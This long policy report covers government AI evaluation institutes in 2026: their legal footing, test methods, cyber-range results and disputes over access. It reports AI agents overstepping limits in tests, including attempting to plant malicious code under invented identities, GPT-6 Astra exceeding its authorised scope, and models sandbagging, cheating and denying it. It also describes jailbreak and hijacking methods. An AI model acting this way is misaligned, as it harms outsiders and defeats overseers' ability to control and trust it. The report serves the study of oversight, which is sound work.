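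In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters say the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more money.

Both predictions could come true. Transformer's account suggests that officials ignored the centre when it was further away, so the move might give its tests more weight. But nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had acted on the tests or overruled them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office has already withheld key documents on the review framework from a nonprofit that had sued for them. The centre has no law of its own to protect its independence, so its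 staff would have to rely on officials who have favoured secrecy.

### The bills to put the centre into law

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That would double the centre's funding, to roughly a quarter to a third of AISI's. The bill would only permit this spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

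Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and remove a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying it was not yet clear how much money or how many experts the centre needed. A bipartisan Senate bill, *S. 3952* (2026), would also establish the centre in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

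hey.paris argues that the original American institute collapsed because it existed only at the executive's discretion, and recommends a statutory basis for Australia's. "Collapsed" is too strong for a centre that has completed dozens of evaluations, but its mandate did change as soon as a new administration wanted it to. A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or rewrite its tasks. It would not protect the centre's findings unless it also dealt with who appoints the director and who decides what to publish.

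### Should the evaluator also be the regulator?

Advocates of stronger institutes argue that a test means little if nobody has to act on it. According to Transformer, no one in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the American centre. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. A voluntary institute can see some of what a company does, but it has much less ability to make the company justify its conduct and cannot impose consequences.

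American regulators already combine testing with enforcement in other industries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices before sale and can later withdraw permission to sell them. Rost rates the agency's accountability for AI devices as "strong", but this is one author's judgement. Most of those devices also do a single narrow task, whereas a frontier model is harder to assess because it can do many different things and may behave differently when it detects a test.

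Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a similar system for frontier AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her plan, NIST would set standards, the government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide said breaches could lead to civil or criminal penalties. The SAFE AI Act would go further and make the centre itself a regulator.

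The main argument against combining the roles, which the Atlantic Council raised about its own proposal, is that developers would become less open. They now often give the American centre versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it can do. If a ban were possible, a company's lawyers might also discourage engineers from discussing problems the testers had not found. The Centre for Future Generations thought the AI Office's double role could make it harder for the office to win companies' trust. It suggested that the office concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution.

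How open developers are with an institute depends on more than its lack of power, however. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with AISI because its work was the best. The American centre cannot punish developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that imposed export controls on Anthropic. Developers therefore already have some reason to worry about what they show the centre.

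One compromise is to separate investigation from enforcement, as the US does in air safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence, but only a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, can ground aircraft or fine airlines. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide their mistakes. An AI institute on this model would have a legal right to test models and publish its findings, and a separate regulator would decide what to do about them. Britain's promised frontier bill, with its binding tests and independent AISI, was a move toward this model.

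This seems better than a purely voluntary institute or a single body with every power. It would protect access and publication, which have proved fragile at the American centre, without making the testers responsible for punishing developers. Developers would still be somewhat guarded, knowing that the regulator could read the findings. Each body would also need its own specialists, and the AI Office already struggles to recruit enough.

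## How does a government test a frontier model, and what have the tests found?

Government testers try to find out what harm a frontier model could help someone do and how easily a user could get past its safeguards. They also check whether a model working on its own stays within its instructions. Most of the detailed public results come from AISI, because the US federal cyber benchmark is classified and the American centre has published very little since June 2026.

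### The steps of an evaluation

AISI described its main methods in December 2025 in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An evaluation before release usually combines several of them:

1. The developer agrees to give the institute access. AISI normally uses the model through an API, in some cases before release and with different safeguards from those on the public version.
2. The institute chooses which risks to test. AISI's main areas are cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, a model's ability to work on its own, and loss of control.
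3. The model answers sets of questions or does short exercises that software can mark. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text.
4. The model attempts longer tasks. In biology, it writes full instructions for an experiment. In cybersecurity, it works as an agent, using tools over many steps to break into a simulated network called a cyber range.
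5. Novices attempt a task with the model's help, and a comparison group attempts it with only the internet. The difference between the groups is the uplift.
6. Experts pose as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards.
7. The institute reports the results to the developer, which can then fix the weaknesses.

AISI does not use every method on every model. A study with volunteers takes much longer to organise than a question set, so it is harder to finish before a model is released. AISI had shared its results mainly with government and the companies until the Trends Report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

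### Drawing out a model's best performance

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the testers set it up badly. An attacker has time to look for a better set-up, so a government that relied on its first attempt could judge a dangerous model safe. Testers therefore try to draw out the best performance the model is capable of, a process they call elicitation.

One method is to improve the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. AISI staff spent two weeks refining a leading model's scaffold and raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as before, so an attacker with a similar scaffold could get the same result for roughly an eighth of the cost.

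Testers can also switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, testers might mistake a blocked request for a lack of ability. The results describe a model that ordinary customers cannot use, but they are still relevant to the public because attackers may get past the filters or steal the weights.

AISI says it may still underestimate models, since it often cannot retrain them and does not always build a custom scaffold.

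### Biology, safeguards and self-replication

The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 but does not show which model got which score. In most of the tests, each model attempted each task ten times.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions and kept them private, so models were less likely to have seen them in training. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored about 1.6 times as high, or roughly 61%.

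AISI also tested whether models can help beginners, since a model's correct answers alone don't show this. Non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

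A feasible plan still has to work in a laboratory. AISI reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates for these studies, and determination may explain why some participants both used the model more and succeeded more often.

To test safeguards, AISI looks for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. It has found one for every system it has tested, but finding them is getting harder for some systems. In its tests on requests related to biological weapons, an expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

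This improvement depends on how much a developer spends on defences. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack between models. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often weaker than those against biological weapons. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect because users can remove the safeguards.

AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as buying computing power. The best success rate on these tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in the summer of 2025. But the tasks are simplified, and models struggled with the later stages, such as keeping a copy running. AISI judged that current models would probably fail under real conditions.

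### Simulated cyberattacks

AISI measures models' progress in cybersecurity partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate was 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

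These exercises are separate, but a real attack links many steps, so AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit.

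The network had no active defenders and few of the security tools a real company might use, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later version from the same model's training). The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

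### How much can ten attempts show?

Going from three successes to six looks like a doubling, but luck has a large effect on ten attempts. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this gives:

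(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

The April version's true success rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The same calculation for 6 successes in 10 runs gives 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so ten runs are too few to determine how much the model improved.

The two versions could still differ even though their intervals overlap, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). With 50 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would not overlap (19–44% and 46–72%).

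The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. But small differences between models on these ranges mean little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gave it as 3 of 10, so one extra success raised the rate by ten percentage points.

### The hardened network

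AISI published a much clearer result on 1 December 2026. Its newest range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The table compares results on the three ranges.

| Published | Model | Range | Completed attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
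| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen attempts are enough to distinguish the models here because their results are so far apart.

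According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also did original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The test still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's security features, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

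### Tests of Chinese models

The American centre has also published evaluations of Chinese models. In its September 2025 tests, it found DeepSeek's models less capable than American ones and easier to hijack. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

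Defenders of open models objected that the centre had presented a weakness of open models in general as a Chinese threat. The centre's mandate to compare American models with those of rival countries gives some reason for suspicion. AISI's findings on open-weight safeguards support the critics' claim that the weakness is general to open models.

AISI's findings on capability match the American centre's. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cybersecurity, according to AISI. In separate tests, AISI put the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays this small, anyone may be able to download a model with cyber capabilities like those of today's restricted models within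 about half a year.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI's own testing led to attempts to harm outsiders. To compare two cyber ranges, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

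Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough at best because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack but did not explain what the agents could do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve in the intended way. But some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

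The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's report exposes the institute's own mistakes, which does not fit well with the idea that the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. Some commentators had raised that possibility, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI could not tell when the agents knew that they were dealing with real people. The same question arises in the incidents that Anthropic reported from its own evaluations, in which its models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

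AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and it could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

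These changes make a repeat less likely but also make the tests less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The loss of realism seems justified, since the maintainer and others whom the agents approached had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions

AISI then tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it a security task with limits on what it was allowed to attack. The model went beyond those limits and completed an attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

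Astra often sent a request for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope clearer, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

These figures seem to contradict OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

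Both findings could be correct. OpenAI used ordinary coding work, while AISI set a hacking task with the cyber classifiers off. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so a model that is better at hacking would have a higher figure even if it started no more attacks. That would not make Astra safer, since completed attacks do the damage.

### Models that notice the test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that spots signs of a simulation may behave better than it would in the real world, or may take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Hiding those signs is difficult. In another experiment, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and took steps to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

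A model could also hide a dangerous ability from testers by underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that reasoned, unprompted, about underperforming, although in a few cases a model recognized that it was being tested and acted differently.

That search relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra can sandbag undetected when testers instruct it to, and that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. AISI has also tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity, which worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a complex task.

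Cheating can distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can score higher than its skill would otherwise allow. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers can correct for this by reading the transcripts, but each transcript may run to millions of tokens.

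### Tasks outgrown and too little time

Some of AISI's tests have become too easy to measure the best models. Its set of separate cyber tasks includes only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six on every attempt. To compare models, AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the newest models can do. Without the limit, those models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle.

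Harder tests take a long time to build. AISI spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that models have solved can still show that a model has passed a dangerous level, but not how far past it the model is.

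Testers also have little time with each model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour in Mythos only after its staff had begun using the model under monitoring. A short review beforehand could not easily reproduce long tasks on a live network. The think tank accepts that testing before release is necessary but wants governments to rely more on gradual release and monitoring.

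This advice works for models that run on a developer's own computers, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters most for open-weight models. The two Mythos Preview results also show that an institute needs to test a model again when the developer updates it, because a later checkpoint may be much stronger.

### Have the tests changed a release?

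The tests have had their clearest effects on safeguards. In July 2025, the American centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a computer. Combined with a trick that hijacked the agent, these weaknesses could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI says that this work and AISI's tests of its biological safeguards led to security improvements. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI also fixed problems that AISI had found in the model's safeguards.

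It is harder to show that a test has delayed or stopped a release. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published the Zero Energy results, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. OpenAI also requires extra security checks before it gives users wider access. It did not say whether it added any of these measures because of AISI's tests.

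## Can the institutes count on access to models and on one another?

Anthropic refused AISI early access to one of its leading models in September 2026. In October, a British minister announced that the institute was testing the newest models again. Because AISI tests models by agreement and most leading developers are American, its work depends on both the companies and the White House. Evaluation institutes can share methods and some testing, but governments have no general system for accepting one another's results.

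### The British dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. AISI was not among them, although it had run the previous version, Mythos 5, in July. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

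AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the refusal in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Its unnamed sources were a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that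 this had "been our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Both companies declined to comment.

The US official's account seems to conflict with de Zoete's letter. If the policy applied to every new model, American testers must have finished testing GPT-6 Astra before AISI received it. If they hadn't, the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

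On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the American request. Officials have not confirmed that link, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than three weeks when Politico published its story.

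The next day, Narayan said on the record that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. He did not name the others, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had started sharing new models again.

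On 1 December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version, which suggests that the company was again sharing models early. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and AISI may have been without some models for longer. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. AISI may still have lost little in practice, because it had paused its own riskiest cyber tests from late July until about the start of October.

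### Why the developer's agreement is not enough

The White House request had no known legal force, but the companies had to choose between disappointing AISI and angering an administration that could restrict their products. Anthropic had particular reason for caution because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from accessing two of the company's models in June. Under such an order, giving British testers access without an exemption could be illegal.

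Even a short American review can use up the time AISI needs to test a model before release. If AISI had to wait out the 30 days that the June executive order allows American agencies, it could start only when the developer's chosen partners got the model. If the developer released the model to everyone that same day, AISI could report weaknesses only after people had started using it.

The American argument for going first has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous to any country that has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. But AISI normally uses models through an API, so it holds no copy that a spy could steal. It has also found weaknesses that American developers then fixed. Joint or simultaneous testing would let the US government protect its systems without losing AISI's help.

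Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They propose that it help British companies that test AI, and do more research on problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. AISI already has influence through its free testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. This work would keep AISI useful during another dispute, but ministers would still lack information about what an unreleased model can do.

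Narayan has drawn a similar lesson. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the newest models but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also argues that Britain needs to develop more of its own technology. That would take years, and AISI would not learn much about an American model from testing a British developer's model.

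By late November the government was still relying on persuasion. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. 10 Downing Street said he had asked AI companies to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce any requirement for companies to accept that help.

### The EU's right to evaluate

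The European Commission can require access to a model, so the EU's AI Office does not depend on goodwill in the same way. But by early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used that power, and there is no public sign that the AI Office obtained the models AISI was denied. If de Zoete's account of Mythos 5.1 is right, the AI Office did not have that model in September either.

The Commission would have had difficulty demanding access. The Act's duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market, and a model available only to American organisations has probably not reached that market. Once a developer sells a model in Europe, the AI Office is in a stronger position than AISI, because it can require access that AISI can only request. Before release, AISI's agreements have given it access that the AI Office may have no right to demand.

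American export controls could also limit what the AI Office gets. The Commission's rules let the office ask for a model's weights, but the US government could forbid a company to send them abroad. The company would then have to break US or EU law, or persuade one side to accept less, such as supervised testing on the company's own computers. Neither side has publicly tested this conflict between the rules.

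### The international network and its joint tests

According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya joined without an institute of its own, and China was not a member.

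In December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Papers published in January 2026 use the new name for exercises done under the old one, so the date of the change is easy to mistake. The new name drops the word "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. It also describes the network's work more accurately, since its members had mostly been comparing ways to test models.

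The network has run three joint exercises:

- In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. The trial was partly a rehearsal for larger exercises.
- In February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to see whether the models would help with crime, invade privacy, infringe intellectual property or give way to jailbreaks.
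- In July 2025, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. They concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

In the language exercise, the testers found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some kinds of harm than others. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore answer it in another language. The testers also found that software and people sometimes marked the same answer differently. They concluded that future tests needed translations suited to each culture and clearer instructions for human markers.

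These exercises did not depend on access to unreleased frontier models. They helped smaller institutes learn how to test, but did not give them the early access that Britain and the United States had negotiated. The published participant lists for the two 2025 exercises include every founding member except the United States, whose developers matter most.

Much of the visible cooperation in 2026 has been between individual institutes. For example, AISI and the American centre jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they could do without help from an American company. In November, Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

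### Could one country accept another's results?

Governments already accept one another's safety tests for chemicals. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, a company can test a chemical in one member country and use the safety data in the others without repeating the test. The laboratory must follow an agreed method, and a national authority must check its work. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the agreed methods or the national checks.

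AISI's work on scaffolds showed that a score depends on the test set-up as well as on the model, so two institutes using different methods could test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was dangerous. They may also have different versions of the model. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whom Kore and Dhawan cite, warn that small changes to a product built on a model can change its behaviour unpredictably, so an old result may not apply to a new version.

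Secrecy makes these differences harder to resolve. The American cyber benchmark is classified, and AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for its tests. Both governments have good reasons for this, particularly for tests involving biological weapons. But a foreign government that sees only the final score cannot check whether the testers missed something. Close allies could share the details through intelligence channels, though that would not help a country outside those arrangements or a regulator that has to justify its decision in court.

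Governments may also doubt one another's motives. The American centre's mandate includes resisting foreign rules that burden American companies, so a European regulator might hesitate to trust its assurance that an American model is safe. American officials, in turn, could suspect that a British or European finding against an American model was biased against American companies.

Institutes often issue no verdict for others to accept. Kore and Dhawan point out that AISI does not certify models as safe. It reports what it found, and each government still has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

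Partial acceptance of one another's results looks more realistic than full mutual recognition. If AISI finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, Australia or Canada can take precautions without repeating the test. If AISI fails to make the model do it, that is weaker evidence, since another team might succeed. Results from safeguard tests transfer even less well, because they depend on language and on the version of the model each country's users receive. An institute with little money could therefore rely on others for warnings about dangerous capabilities and spend its own time on local languages and systems.

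### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have held their own talks on AI. Their officials discussed it during trade talks, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

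In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This is less ambitious than testing each other's models. The two governments could compare ways of detecting a dangerous capability without revealing which of their own models have it.

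The incident channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and companies do not always notice quickly what their agents are doing, as the Medicare incident in Australia suggests.

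Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Officials had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

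The following day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On military AI, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than President Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent was describing a conversation and did not say how either country would verify the other's compliance.

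The dialogue has so far produced political commitments and a plan for a hotline, but no announced exchange of test results. The contest over technology could also end the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

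## Do voluntary commitments hold, and how do they become binding?

AI developers have only partly kept many of their voluntary commitments and have ignored others. In 2026, Anthropic formally withdrew one of the best known. Governments can give such commitments legal force through statutes, official codes or contracts, and can also pressure companies without any law.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

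In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise what the companies promised:

- to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities, and to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
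- to protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws;
- to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a developer behind its rivals could release its most powerful model yet without the commitments applying to it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

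Sixteen companies made further promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Longterm Wiki, they agreed to publish safety frameworks, define thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not develop or deploy models beyond those thresholds. The White House commitments included no promise to halt development or deployment. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025.

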